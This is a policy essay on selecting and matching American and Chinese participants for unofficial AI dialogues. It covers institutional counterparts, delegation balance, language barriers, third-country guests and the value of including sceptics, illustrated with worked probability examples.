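The Foreign Ministry's list of agencies does not fully fit either American explanation. China's delegation included diplomats and officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the main economic planning agency. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. But the list gives only agencies, so it does not show whether anyone present had ever tested a model. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting focused on military AI, which the Chinese account does not mention.

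The leaders' different responsibilities explain the drift better than a shortage of experts on one side does. An official in charge of relations with the United States would have been neglecting his job if he had ignored chip controls. Better matching would probably not have produced an agreement, though, because China would have objected to the controls whoever led its delegation.

Asia Society also blames the staffing for the channel's collapse after Trump took office. This is harder to accept, because the new administration had little interest in such talks and, as Singer and colleagues note, rescinded Biden's main AI order within hours. The argument does have some support, since the special envoy's position disappeared, while the AI Safety Institute lost its director and its name but kept many of its functions.

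The delegations at the official talks in New York in September 2026 were well matched for trade, but not for AI. According to China Daily, He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and all three deal with trade. The Treasury has seldom had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the agencies that do. In China, Ding Xuexiang oversees technology policy.

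Before the talks, the organizer can ask both delegations what they expect to discuss and what each person is, or was, responsible for. A former Chinese diplomat who handled North America is a good counterpart for a U.S. diplomat who handled East Asia, but not for a former U.S. technology envoy.

### Institutions by function

Peter Jones, whose handbook on Track II work supplied some of the published selection criteria, once met two groups that each thought their own politics messy and the other side's orderly, and each was waiting for the other to move first. Guest and colleagues report that he broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Americans and Chinese can easily make the same mistake about AI policy, because each side assumes that the rest of the other's government will follow an official with an impressive title.

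Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test advanced models have little power. A convenor who wants both expertise and authority therefore needs at least two people from each country, and sometimes one country has nobody who does the same job as the other's participant.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing by a government agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | **No known counterpart** |
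| Model testing by state-backed institutes | **No close counterpart** | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); CAICT, an industry ministry institute |
| Representation among national AI safety institutes | CAISI | CnAISDA |
| Advice to leaders from inside government | White House science office | Central Science and Technology Commission |
| Advice to leaders from university institutes and ministry think tanks | **No close counterpart** | Tsinghua's institutes; CCID, an industry ministry think tank |
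| Foreign policy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Military | Defense Department; National Security Agency | People's Liberation Army, including the Central Military Commission's science commission |
| Frontier development by companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| Frontier development by a semi-governmental laboratory | **No close counterpart** | BAAI |
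| Independent research | Many think tanks and university centres | Concordia AI; **few others** |

Whether a cell is empty is partly a matter of judgement. For example, some American professors advise presidents, but the State Department doesn't rely on any university institute as heavily as the Chinese Foreign Ministry relies on Tsinghua.

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it cannot license a model or stop a release. In 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

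US officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers by mid-2026, according to Asia Society. CAISI also assesses Chinese models, which would make it awkward for its staff to join a dialogue with the people who built them. A former CAISI staff member may be a better choice for an unofficial dialogue, because they can explain its methods without seeming to collect evidence.

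CnAISDA is a network that several Chinese participants in IDAIS helped to build. It is not an agency like CAISI and does not test models itself. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. In a mid-2025 study, Singer and colleagues found that its website existed only in English, and they could not establish exactly how the network relates to the government.

An American who invites "someone from CnAISDA" will therefore get someone from one of its members, and the members do very different work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have technical staff who test models. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua studies policy. CCID, unlike the others, had little previous connection to AI. It provides services to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has an arm that works with the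 military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be administrative, or that it may represent industrial development alongside the safety specialists.

For a former CAISI tester, the best counterpart is probably at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. BAAI is a harder choice because its presence might worry an American university's lawyers. The US government added it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under Zeng Yi, also appears to test Chinese models. It serves the city, although its short name, Beijing-AISI, makes it sound like the national institute.

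Some Tsinghua scholars are hard to match because they combine jobs that several people do in Washington. Xue Lan leads the university's institute on AI governance, chairs the national expert committee on the subject and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. An American professor of public policy may hold the same academic rank without any of his access to government. A convenor could match him with both a scholar and a former White House official, but the American side would then use two places for one Chinese guest.

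Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutes have the links to the security services that such work needs, though China may have a secret programme. Either way, an American from one of these laboratories might attend a dialogue without meeting anyone who can discuss similar tests.

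### The October 2025 delegations

The dialogue on the digital economy is one of the few Track II dialogues to publish full lists of participants. Its eighth round, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, had 16 Chinese members and eight Americans (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025). The table sorts all 24 by the main post listed for each.

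| Background | Chinese members | American members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Cai Yimao (chips), Qu Qiang | None |
| Cybersecurity institute | Wen Zhumu | None |
| Research and teaching on policy, law, trade and other subjects | Gong Ke, Liang Zheng, Tu Xinquan, Wang Chunhui, Xiao Qian, Xu Peixi, Zhang Weizhi | Dennis Blair, Graham Webster |
| Trade associations | Hao Yeli, Peng Lihui, Wang Junjie | Naomi Wilson |
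| Investment, banking and insurance | Wang Hongmei, Xu Lin | Clifford Chiu, Ryan Cunningham, Yancy Molnar |
| Chip industry | Li Wei | None |
| Consultancy | None | Paul Triolo |
| Non-profit convenor | None | Stephen Orlins |
| AI model developer or tester | None | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. Gong Ke directs an institute on AI strategy at the China Academy of Engineering and may know more about the technology than his post suggests. Xu Lin chairs an investment fund but was also the Chinese convenor. The list describes Blair, who led the Americans, only as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina, but he is a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific and later served as Director of National Intelligence. Matching the delegations by listed title would have paired him with a Chinese professor.

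The obvious imbalance is that there were two Chinese participants for every American. If all 24 people had spoken for the same time, the Chinese side would have taken 40 minutes of every hour. With eight people on each side, each delegation would have had 30 minutes and each speaker would have had more time. Small groups would also have been easier to arrange, because nobody would have had to face two or three people from the other side.

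Delegations of equal size would have done little to reduce the difference in backgrounds. Ten of the 16 Chinese members came from universities and research institutes, compared with two of the eight Americans. If the National Committee had brought 16 Americans with the same mix of backgrounds, six would have come from investment and insurance, and the delegation would still have had no chip scientist.

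The agenda covered semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G networks and official talks on the digital economy. On chips, the Chinese delegation had the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, the executive secretary of the semiconductor association and an industry executive. None of the Americans was listed as holding a post in the chip industry or chip research. Some may have known the subject well from earlier jobs, and Triolo has followed Chinese technology for years, but they would have struggled to check a technical claim by Cai.

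Other pairs were quite closely matched. Webster works at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Wilson represents American technology companies and Peng Lihui represents Chinese electronics companies, although Chinese trade associations tend to be closer to the government. Chiu and Cunningham could exchange views on investment with Xu.

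Neither delegation had anyone whose listed post involved building or testing advanced models. On AI safety, the Chinese had Xiao and Liang Zheng, both senior figures at the Tsinghua institute that belongs to CnAISDA, while the Americans had nobody from CAISI or an AI company. The participants seem to have recognised the gap, since they recommended that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a separate high-level dialogue on losing control of AI. They also advised governments to put more technical experts on their own delegations.

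The lopsided delegation does not mean the round failed. The subject was the digital economy, so investors and trade associations had good reason to be there, and the recommendations, which both sides had to accept, include concerns from both countries. They call for narrower national security restrictions on trade, which suits China, and for governments to respect intellectual property and avoid excess industrial capacity, which are familiar American demands.

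A convenor planning a future round of AI talks with eight seats per side could start with the questions on the agenda. If one of them is how to compare safety tests, each side needs someone who runs such tests, and the convenor should find those two people before inviting more investors.

### Matching by rank, function or specialty

Governments care about rank. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi to the new AI talks. Cai ranks fifth in the Communist Party, serves as Xi's chief of staff and has influence over the internet regulator. No American official has the same combination of roles. MacCarthy and Schonander advised Washington to match his political weight and send technical experts from the main agencies. He Lifeng led the September talks instead.

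Rank matters even in unofficial meetings, because a retired vice minister may not come if the most senior American is a programme manager. But rank is a weaker guide to what someone can do. The Chinese Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad, but it cannot direct the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the armed forces. A retired ambassador and a retired American under secretary may be equal in protocol, yet neither may be able to get a question about testing answered. Matching by rank works best for the heads of delegation, who open the meeting and later brief officials.

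Matching by function suits practical subjects, such as the incident channel that the governments announced in September 2026. According to Berkowitz, it was unclear at the time what each side would have to tell the other. People who have handled cyber incidents could suggest answers. They might come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on the American side and, on the Chinese side, from CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which helped write China's main framework on AI risks. These organisations have different powers, but former staff of both would know what a useful warning contains and how often warnings turn out to be false.

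Specialists who have done the same work can sometimes keep talking when the wider group is stuck. Jones suggests that if a group of Indians and Pakistanis reaches deadlock, a smaller working group of submariners from both countries might get past it, because their shared experience gives them a basis for trust. Guest and colleagues cite this example but report no result from such a group, so the only support it offers is Jones's judgement as an experienced organiser.

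Military AI seems a good subject for the same approach. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers who have worked in command centres could write such scenarios together. Unlike most diplomats, they would know how much time a commander has to question a machine's recommendation.

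The comparison with submariners, who do roughly the same work in any navy, is weaker for model testing, because two people called "AI safety evaluator" may do different work. Chinese institutes test whether models will help make chemical weapons, but also whether they produce outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image. An American evaluator who expected to discuss weapons could find that her counterpart has spent the year on political content. Asking each candidate for a recent paper or a description of a recent test would reveal such a mismatch before the invitations go out.

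Specialists also tend to have less access than current and former officials, so a working group needs a way to get its results to people who can use them. One reasonable arrangement is to choose specialists for the working groups first and then add people with relevant government experience, who hear the results in the full session. Convenors who begin with eminent names often have few seats left for anyone else. The convenor can ignore rank except when choosing the two delegation heads.

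### Language as a filter

Most AI dialogues can run in English, since many Chinese AI experts speak it well. Guest and colleagues mention that organizers could reduce language barriers by choosing participants partly for fluent English, but warn that this could exclude promising people. Organizers can easily overlook this loss because the excluded people never appear on the list.

American engineers rarely need to speak Chinese to attend these dialogues, but Chinese engineers may need good English. Those who speak it well are more likely to have studied or worked abroad and to know Western ideas about AI risk. They may agree with the Americans more readily than their colleagues would, and the Americans could leave too optimistic about opinion in China. This effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, whose main international conferences are in English, than for military officers, regulators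 and security engineers.

Interpreters let these people take part, but if the interpreter speaks after each participant, a six-hour day contains about three hours of discussion. Simultaneous interpretation saves the time but needs equipment and very good interpreters. Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages. A convenor also has to trust them with everything the participants say.

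Fluent speakers can still misunderstand one another. The October 2025 participants pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both safety and security and does not exactly match American ideas of "AI security". The American term, they wrote, centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. If a Chinese regulator says that a model has passed its *anquan* tests, the regulator may partly mean that it avoids forbidden political content, while an American may take this to mean that it will not help anyone make a weapon.

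Translation can also change the emphasis. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. Guest and colleagues cite research suggesting that small, accidental errors in translating Chinese documents contributed to American misunderstandings of China's AI policy.

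A shared glossary helps with both problems, and writing one can be useful work for a dialogue. Guest and colleagues note that a joint glossary seems to have helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Writing a glossary requires bilingual people who understand the technology, so the convenor may want one such person on each side, even if they have little standing.

### Participants from third countries

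The October 2025 participants suggested that Washington and Beijing invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks. Guest and colleagues also lean towards including people from a range of countries. They argue that participants may then be less inclined to treat the meeting as a contest that one side must win, and outsiders may be less inclined to accuse them of dealing with an adversary. Other countries also have expertise that a meeting between only two countries would miss.

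Matching the delegations is difficult because most AI experts from outside the United States and China live in countries allied with the United States. Of the ten countries that had published the most AI research when Guest and colleagues wrote, only India was neither one of the two rivals nor a clear American ally. Suppose an organiser invites eight Americans, eight Chinese and one person each from Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The organiser may see a balanced group with four neutral guests, but a Chinese participant may count 11 people from the American side, eight from China and one Singaporean.

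Inviting people from neutral countries or China's partners would balance the numbers, but Guest and colleagues think it could bring in more participants without relevant expertise. India is a possible compromise because its AI safety institute, like CnAISDA, is a network of existing organisations, so an Indian participant would understand the arrangement. But when India announced the institute in January 2025, it did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI. India also has its own disputes with China, so a Chinese delegation might not regard an Indian participant as neutral.

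A wider group also finds it harder to agree, because its members have more varied views and interests. This matters most when the aim is a joint text, and less when people are comparing how they test models, since they can learn from one another without agreeing.

Third countries can also provide some of the missing counterparts. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since its early days and has approached Chinese organisations. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. A British or Singaporean tester could meet someone from the Shanghai AI Laboratory when no American tester can come, or work with BAAI when American lawyers object. The Americans would then hear about the Chinese tests second-hand and would have to trust the person who told them.

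The people who can play this role usually come from institutes that already cooperate with Washington. In November 2024 the United States and other governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes without China, with the American institute as its first chair. A Chinese participant could reasonably see a British tester as aligned with the United States. Singapore is the easiest place to look because it has good relations with both countries, but it has few experts, and they receive many invitations.

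## The risk of inviting only sympathetic voices

A convenor can match every American tester with a Chinese counterpart and still invite only people who already think their countries should cooperate on AI. Few dialogues could start without such sympathisers. But if nobody else attends, the participants may agree on things that neither government would accept, officials at home may ignore their reports, and the other side may find them easy to influence.

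### How a guest list drifts

Sceptics can end up missing from a dialogue without anyone deciding to exclude them. People who distrust the other side, or doubt that talking to it achieves anything, are less likely to give up a week for a meeting. Those who do come can be tiring to deal with, so the convenor thinks of others first when planning the next round. The host institution in the other country may also object to a particular name.

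Suppose that 20 Americans are qualified to attend a dialogue in Beijing, half of them sympathisers and half sceptics. The convenor, remembering earlier meetings, invites nine sympathisers and six sceptics. Six sympathisers and three sceptics accept. The Chinese host then asks the convenor to leave out one of the sceptics, and the convenor agrees because they need the host's help with other matters. Sceptics now make up a quarter of the delegation, down from half of the qualified people.

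The published selection criteria also favour sympathisers, because someone who wants to solve the problem and gets on well with others is more likely to be one. Guest and colleagues also suggest that organisers can choose working group members who will find it easy to talk to one another. They recognise the danger of a one-sided list and recommend inviting people with diverse views about the other countries taking part. But they don't explain what to do about a well-informed critic of China who is likely to be unpleasant in discussion.

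Calls for broader participation can miss the problem because they focus on the range of professions rather than opinions. Xu and Sun, for example, wanted more scientists and company staff in AI dialogues. They saw it as an advantage that academics tend to concentrate on technical questions and avoid an "alarmist attitude" to existential risks. A delegation could include a diplomat, an engineer and a professor, as they wanted, who all have the same opinion of China.

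### False agreement

Participants who favour cooperation agree with one another easily, and they may mistake this for agreement between their countries. Suppose that four in ten specialists in each country favour a shared register of AI incidents, but eight in ten of those at the meeting do. If we pick one participant at random from each delegation, the chance that both favour the register is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If we instead pick one specialist at random from each country, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Participants would therefore find shared support for the register four times as often as it exists outside the meeting, even if everyone spoke honestly.

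If everyone at a meeting is sympathetic, their joint proposal may fail to address the objections most likely to defeat it, because nobody present held them. The participants then learn of those objections when a ministry rejects the proposal. In the US–China nuclear dialogue, the Chinese experts appeared to support official talks unanimously, but the Americans could infer little from this about what the Party would decide.

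Participants in current AI dialogues also report a good deal of common ground. Samm Sacks told NPR that she hears a sense of "shared vulnerability" in the Track II meetings she attends, according to KPBS. Jack Shanahan said that Chinese participants see their country as an underdog in AI, but that some were telling him for the first time that the subject was too important not to discuss. In the same weeks, Washington was threatening sanctions over distillation, and Beijing was accusing Washington of following a "Cold War playbook".

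Both pictures could be accurate, since experts often worry about things their governments have not yet acted on. But if Chinese participants sound more willing to talk than they did three years ago, Chinese opinion may have changed or different people may be attending. A convenor can partly separate these explanations by looking only at people who came to both the earlier and later meetings. If those people have changed their minds, that is stronger evidence that Chinese opinion has changed.

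Guest and colleagues suggest that a meeting's public summary could list the questions on which participants remain uncertain or divided. This takes little effort and makes false agreement easier to spot. If the convenor can't think of anything to list, the delegation probably needs different people.

### Reports that officials discount

Someone who has argued for cooperation with China for twenty years will probably report favorably on a dialogue. Officials know this, so they learn little from the report, even if it is honest and the meeting went well.

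Guest and colleagues warn that a dialogue may lose influence with audiences that think it more dovish or more hawkish than they are. Pugwash met suspicion in Washington, and it also lost the attention of some groups that thought it too hostile to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to avoid association with one political party and funding from foundations known for strongly hawkish or dovish views of a participating country.

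A participant's background can partly offset this risk. A Pentagon official may give more weight to Shanahan's impression of Chinese opinion than to a peace campaigner's, because a retired general seems less likely to have started out trusting the PLA. But Shanahan has attended such talks for years and defends them in public, so some officials may already see him as a sympathiser.

### Influence and the Sanya Initiative

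Hosts can also influence participants without recruiting or paying them. Someone who enjoys the meetings and hopes to be invited back has a reason not to offend. A host that keeps inviting the people who repeat its arguments at home, and quietly drops the others, will end up with a group of foreigners who help promote its views. A sceptical delegate is more likely than a sympathetic one to notice when an argument the host made over dinner reappears in the draft statement.

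The Sanya Initiative, a series of meetings between retired American and Chinese generals and admirals that began in 2008, is a contested example. William Owens, a retired admiral and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was a leading figure on the American side. The Chinese host was the China Association for International Friendly Contact. In a 2013 paper for the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, Mark Stokes and Russell Hsiao linked the association to the liaison department of the Chinese military's General Political Department, which was then in charge of the military's political work. The liaison department's job included influencing foreigners.

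In November 2009 Owens argued in the Financial Times that Washington should review the Taiwan Relations Act, the law behind American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has long wanted those sales to stop. The article doesn't show that the meetings persuaded him, as a critic might claim, because he may have reached his opinion independently or before the first meeting. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the host persuaded a participant or the participant already agreed with it.

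The organisers presented the meetings as a way to build trust between the two militaries. In the participants' defence, retired officers have no power to make concessions, and any Chinese body able to bring together former PLA generals would have had links to the PLA. The nuclear dialogue, which the American government funded, also had a partner with such links.

This is a good argument for meeting retired Chinese officers. It is a weaker argument for the choice of host, because an organisation whose work includes influencing foreigners has different aims from a research institute. American convenors can reduce the risk by telling their participants exactly who the host is, paying their own delegation's costs and refusing to let the host remove names. They can also brief their own government before and after, as Shanahan's group did.

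### The value of biased advice

Neutral participants may not be the best way to balance a one-sided list. *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), by the political scientist Randall Calvert, models a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice. It shows that, in some reasonable circumstances, this person should choose sources that share their own leanings, even if neutral advice is at least as easy to get.

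Advice is only useful if it might change what someone does. A leader who dislikes a proposal will ignore praise for it from its usual supporters, but praise from an adviser who normally shares that dislike gives the leader a reason to reconsider. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this argument to foreign policy. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

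In an example with invented numbers, an American official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Beijing is sincere about a plan to share warnings of AI incidents. A sympathiser who has met the Chinese experts would report that Beijing is sincere with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.7 if it isn't. For a sceptic, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.1.

The sympathiser might report "sincere" because Beijing is sincere and the sympathiser noticed (0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285), or because Beijing isn't sincere and the sympathiser was too generous (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Given that report, the chance that Beijing is sincere is 0.285 / 0.775, or about 0.37. If the same report comes from the sceptic, the chance is 0.18 / 0.25, or 0.72.

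| Who reports | Official's belief after "sincere" | Official's belief after "not sincere" |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathiser | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Sceptic | 0.72 | 0.16 |

If the official will support the plan only when the chance of sincerity is above one half, the sympathiser's report can never change the official's decision. Six sympathisers would have to report "sincere" to raise the official's estimate to 0.73, about as high as one sceptic's report of "sincere" would raise it. The six would also have to reach that opinion independently, which is unlikely after three days of shared meals.

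A warning from a sympathiser carries more weight than one from a sceptic because it is less expected. This matters most when an official starts out hopeful. If the official puts the chance that the other side is sincere at 0.8, a sceptic's warning lowers it only to 0.64 and the plan goes ahead. The same warning from a sympathiser lowers it to 0.40, which is enough to stop the plan. A delegation with both kinds of participant can therefore give both hopeful and doubtful officials information that might change their minds.

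One sympathiser and one sceptic together also tell the doubtful official more than either does alone. If both report "sincere", the official's belief in sincerity rises to 0.78, and if neither does, it falls to 0.03. More often than not, as expected, only the sympathiser reports "sincere", and belief drops to 0.21. These figures assume that the two form their opinions independently.

This example does not show that a mixed list is better than a list of sceptics. Two sceptics who both reported "sincere" would raise the doubtful official's belief to 0.94, and the sceptic in the example is better than the sympathiser at telling the two situations apart. The reasons to include sympathisers mostly concern the meeting itself. Chinese participants may tell a known critic less, which would leave the critic with less to report.

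A sceptic's bias is useful only up to a point. Suppose the sceptic would report "sincere" with probability 0.15 if Beijing is sincere and 0.1 if it isn't. A favourable report would then raise the official's belief only to 0.39, and an unfavourable one would leave it at 0.29, almost where it started. A participant who would give the same report whatever the evidence, whether favourable or unfavourable, tells the official nothing. The official also has to know each participant's leanings, so a sceptic who keeps their doubts private has no special value as a messenger.

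Advisers may also change what they say because of who else is advising. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to stop consulting the aligned one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias increases further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. Similarly, a sceptic in a dialogue who expects a colleague to give an overly optimistic account might exaggerate in the other direction. Convenors can discourage this by asking each of them to write an account before seeing the other's.

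### Experiments and treaties

Political scientists have studied a similar effect among leaders. Many think that voters accept peace with an enemy more readily from a hawk, a leader who favours confrontation, than from a dove, who favours compromise. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited China in 1972.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran an experiment in April and May 2017 on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced very tense relations with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he had changed nothing. All respondents said whether they approved of how he was doing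 his job.

Withdrawing troops raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if the president was a dove and by 12 if he was a hawk. Respondents were more confident that the withdrawal served the national interest when a hawk ordered it, and they saw a hawk who did so as a moderate. If they then read that China had responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove. If they read that China had taken advantage of the withdrawal, they penalised both, but the dove more.

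Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) reach a related conclusion in *The Ratification Premium*, using a mathematical model instead of a survey. In the model, a president wants the legislature to ratify an arms control treaty. The president knows whether the adversary will comply, but most legislators do not. A very dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the adversary will cheat, so legislators cannot take the president's word that a treaty is safe.

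The model also includes a legislator who specialises in defence, knows as much as the president and would never support a treaty that the adversary will break. When this person endorses the treaty, the others can believe it. A hawkish specialist may demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement remains credible even if everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more for an unsafe treaty.

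Kreps and colleagues compared this model with two pairs of treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had no trouble with ratification. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval for his treaty by offering more defence spending, but withdrew it in 1980 after a series of crises changed American opinion of the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval for his in 2010 by agreeing to a major programme to modernise American nuclear weapons, but only 32 per cent of the Republican senators who voted supported it. Kreps and colleagues chose the four treaties to trace how the bargaining worked, and they are well suited to that, but the sample is too small to show how large the effect usually is.

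The experiment's 23-point difference doesn't carry over to unofficial talks, because it measured what the public thought of a president who had withdrawn troops, and few voters will ever hear what a retired official reported after a private meeting. Even in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on Obama's New START treaty, 83 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had heard little or nothing about it.

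The legislators in the treaty model are a closer match for the officials and congressional staff who might read a dialogue report, since they know less than the specialist and look to someone they trust. The comparison also suggests that the sceptic has to attend, because a specialist's endorsement is informative only if the specialist has the facts. A famous critic of China who praises a dialogue after reading a two-page summary knows no more about it than the official does.

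Both studies also help to explain why sceptics are hard to recruit. The hawk in the experiment lost less support than the dove, but still lost some, so a sceptic who speaks well of a dialogue can expect criticism from former allies. A sceptic may also want something in return for an endorsement, such as a sentence on verification in the joint statement or an acknowledgement that the United States will keep its chip controls. The other delegation may find these demands annoying. But if the convenor can disclose what the sceptic asked for, readers can judge what concessions the endorsement required.

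Kreps and colleagues also note that the evidence on leaders is mixed. Some studies find that leaders act against their known leanings, while others find that hawks choose hawkish policies. Convenors should expect most sceptics to stay sceptical. In the invented example, the sceptic reports "sincere" only a quarter of the time. A sceptic who praised every meeting would soon lose the reputation that made the praise valuable.

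### The case against sceptics

Some people have built careers on distrusting China. In a private meeting, such a person may make speeches for readers at home, who will be more interested in an account of confronting the Chinese delegation than in progress on a definition. The Chinese participants then have to answer with speeches of their own, especially if a superior is in the room.

A leak would do more lasting damage. A Chinese engineer might lose their job if an admission about a failed safety test became public. The Chatham House norm depends on goodwill, and a convenor can only punish a breach by no longer inviting the person responsible. Sarah Beran told NPR that both sides need to feel confident that a Track II meeting is "a safe space to talk about issues". One serious leak could destroy that confidence in other dialogues too.

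Sceptics may also silence people without doing anything wrong. A junior Chinese researcher may say nothing about a weakness in her institute's work if someone across the table has called for sanctions on it. In the earlier scoring example, a nervous scholar was worth about half as much as a relaxed one, and a hostile listener could make several people nervous at once. The discussion suffers immediately, whereas any benefit from inviting the sceptic comes later, if the sceptic goes home with something favourable to say.

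Guest and colleagues suggest asking participants to set aside wider disagreements between the two countries, and avoiding discussion of military uses of AI because people tend to see national security as a contest. This would make these problems less likely, but it would also make the meeting less useful to a sceptic, whose main doubt is often whether Beijing would keep an agreement. If the agenda forbids such questions, the sceptic will go home with the same doubts. Guest and colleagues accept that leaving them out is a difficult trade-off.

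These dangers justify excluding some candidates, but not everyone who distrusts the other side, since sympathisers can also leak, make speeches and intimidate junior colleagues. Kaye's advice to include some initially hostile people still seems sound, even if a few go home with a worse opinion of their adversary. If that opinion is accurate, their governments are better off knowing it.

### Choosing a sceptic

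A convenor can start by asking each candidate what would change their mind. One might say they would take Chinese safety commitments more seriously if a laboratory could show that it had delayed a release after a failed test. The dialogue might answer that person's question. A candidate who says nothing would change their mind is probably the uninformative kind of sceptic and would also have little reason to listen.

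Candidates should know the subject, or officials will have no reason to prefer a candidate's judgement to their own. A convenor could look among former export control officials, retired intelligence analysts and former congressional staff. Party membership is a poor guide to a candidate's views, since both American parties contain people who want more contact with China and people who want less. A record of published arguments is better evidence, and former colleagues can say whether the person keeps confidences. People who are running for office or host political programmes have strong reasons to talk about the meeting, so a convenor would usually do better to brief them separately.

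At least two sceptics should attend. A lone sceptic tends to become the delegation's designated critic and may feel obliged to object to everything, while the others leave the difficult questions to that person. Two sceptics can disagree with each other, which shows the Chinese side that American distrust comes in different forms. At the acceptance and objection rates in the guest-list example, a convenor who wanted three sceptics to attend would have to invite nine.

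The meeting also needs time for the sceptics' concerns. One option is to hold an early session on whether each side believes the other would keep an agreement, then move to technical subjects. Participants who have already stated their main objection may find it easier to discuss how to test a model. The convenor should tell the other delegation in advance who is coming and why, so nobody takes the invitation as an insult.

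Sceptics are more likely to attend if they can record their disagreement. A joint statement could include a short paragraph of reservations, or participants could decline to sign it without leaving the group. This makes the statement look less united, but an official learns more from seeing that a known critic signed the main part and objected to one section than from reading a unanimous text full of general phrases.

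If no suitable sceptic will come, the convenor can ask one to read the draft statement before publication. This would reveal objections that the participants had missed, though it might take a few days. But the sceptic would not have met the other delegation, so officials would have little reason to trust the sceptic's opinion of its sincerity.

Outside observers are another substitute. Guest and colleagues describe the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the dangers of genetic engineering. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists had stopped people from dismissing the recommendations as the work of a secretive group. Openness suited a scientific meeting whose results needed public support. Guest and colleagues suspect that confidentiality usually matters more in AI dialogues, and it would certainly matter more to an engineer from a Chinese company.

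### Who counts as a Chinese sceptic

Americans who ask for "a Chinese sceptic" may have very different people in mind.

| What the person doubts | Typical view | How a favourable report might sound in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| American intentions | Washington uses AI safety to hold China back | Surprising, so worth attention |
| Extreme AI risks | Warnings about losing control are exaggerated | Surprising about the risks, less so about the Americans |
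| Beijing's own policy | China should be more open about its failures | Predictable from someone who already likes foreign ideas |

A critic of Beijing's policy may be the Chinese participant who most interests an American, and may need protection from publicity. But in Calvert's terms this person is a sympathiser, so their praise for a dialogue would do little to convince a doubtful official in Beijing. The closest Chinese equivalent to an American who distrusts China is an expert who distrusts the United States.

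People who sincerely distrust American motives are harder to identify in China, because that distrust is close to the official position and people who privately disagree can safely repeat it. An article in Chinese that criticised cooperation on AI safety before the government had taken a position would be better evidence, as would a career that depends on China doing without American technology. KPBS reports that experts see the Chinese side as worried about regime stability and about making its own hardware, while the Americans worry more about hacking and loss of control. People who work on domestic security or chip production are therefore more likely to have serious doubts than the international relations scholars whom foreign convenors usually meet.

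Chinese opponents of the dialogue may get permission to travel more easily than critics of the government do, but foreign convenors rarely know them. They may not publish in English, and their institutes may never have hosted foreigners. The Chinese convenor can probably find them if the American convenor asks for someone who argued against holding the dialogue.

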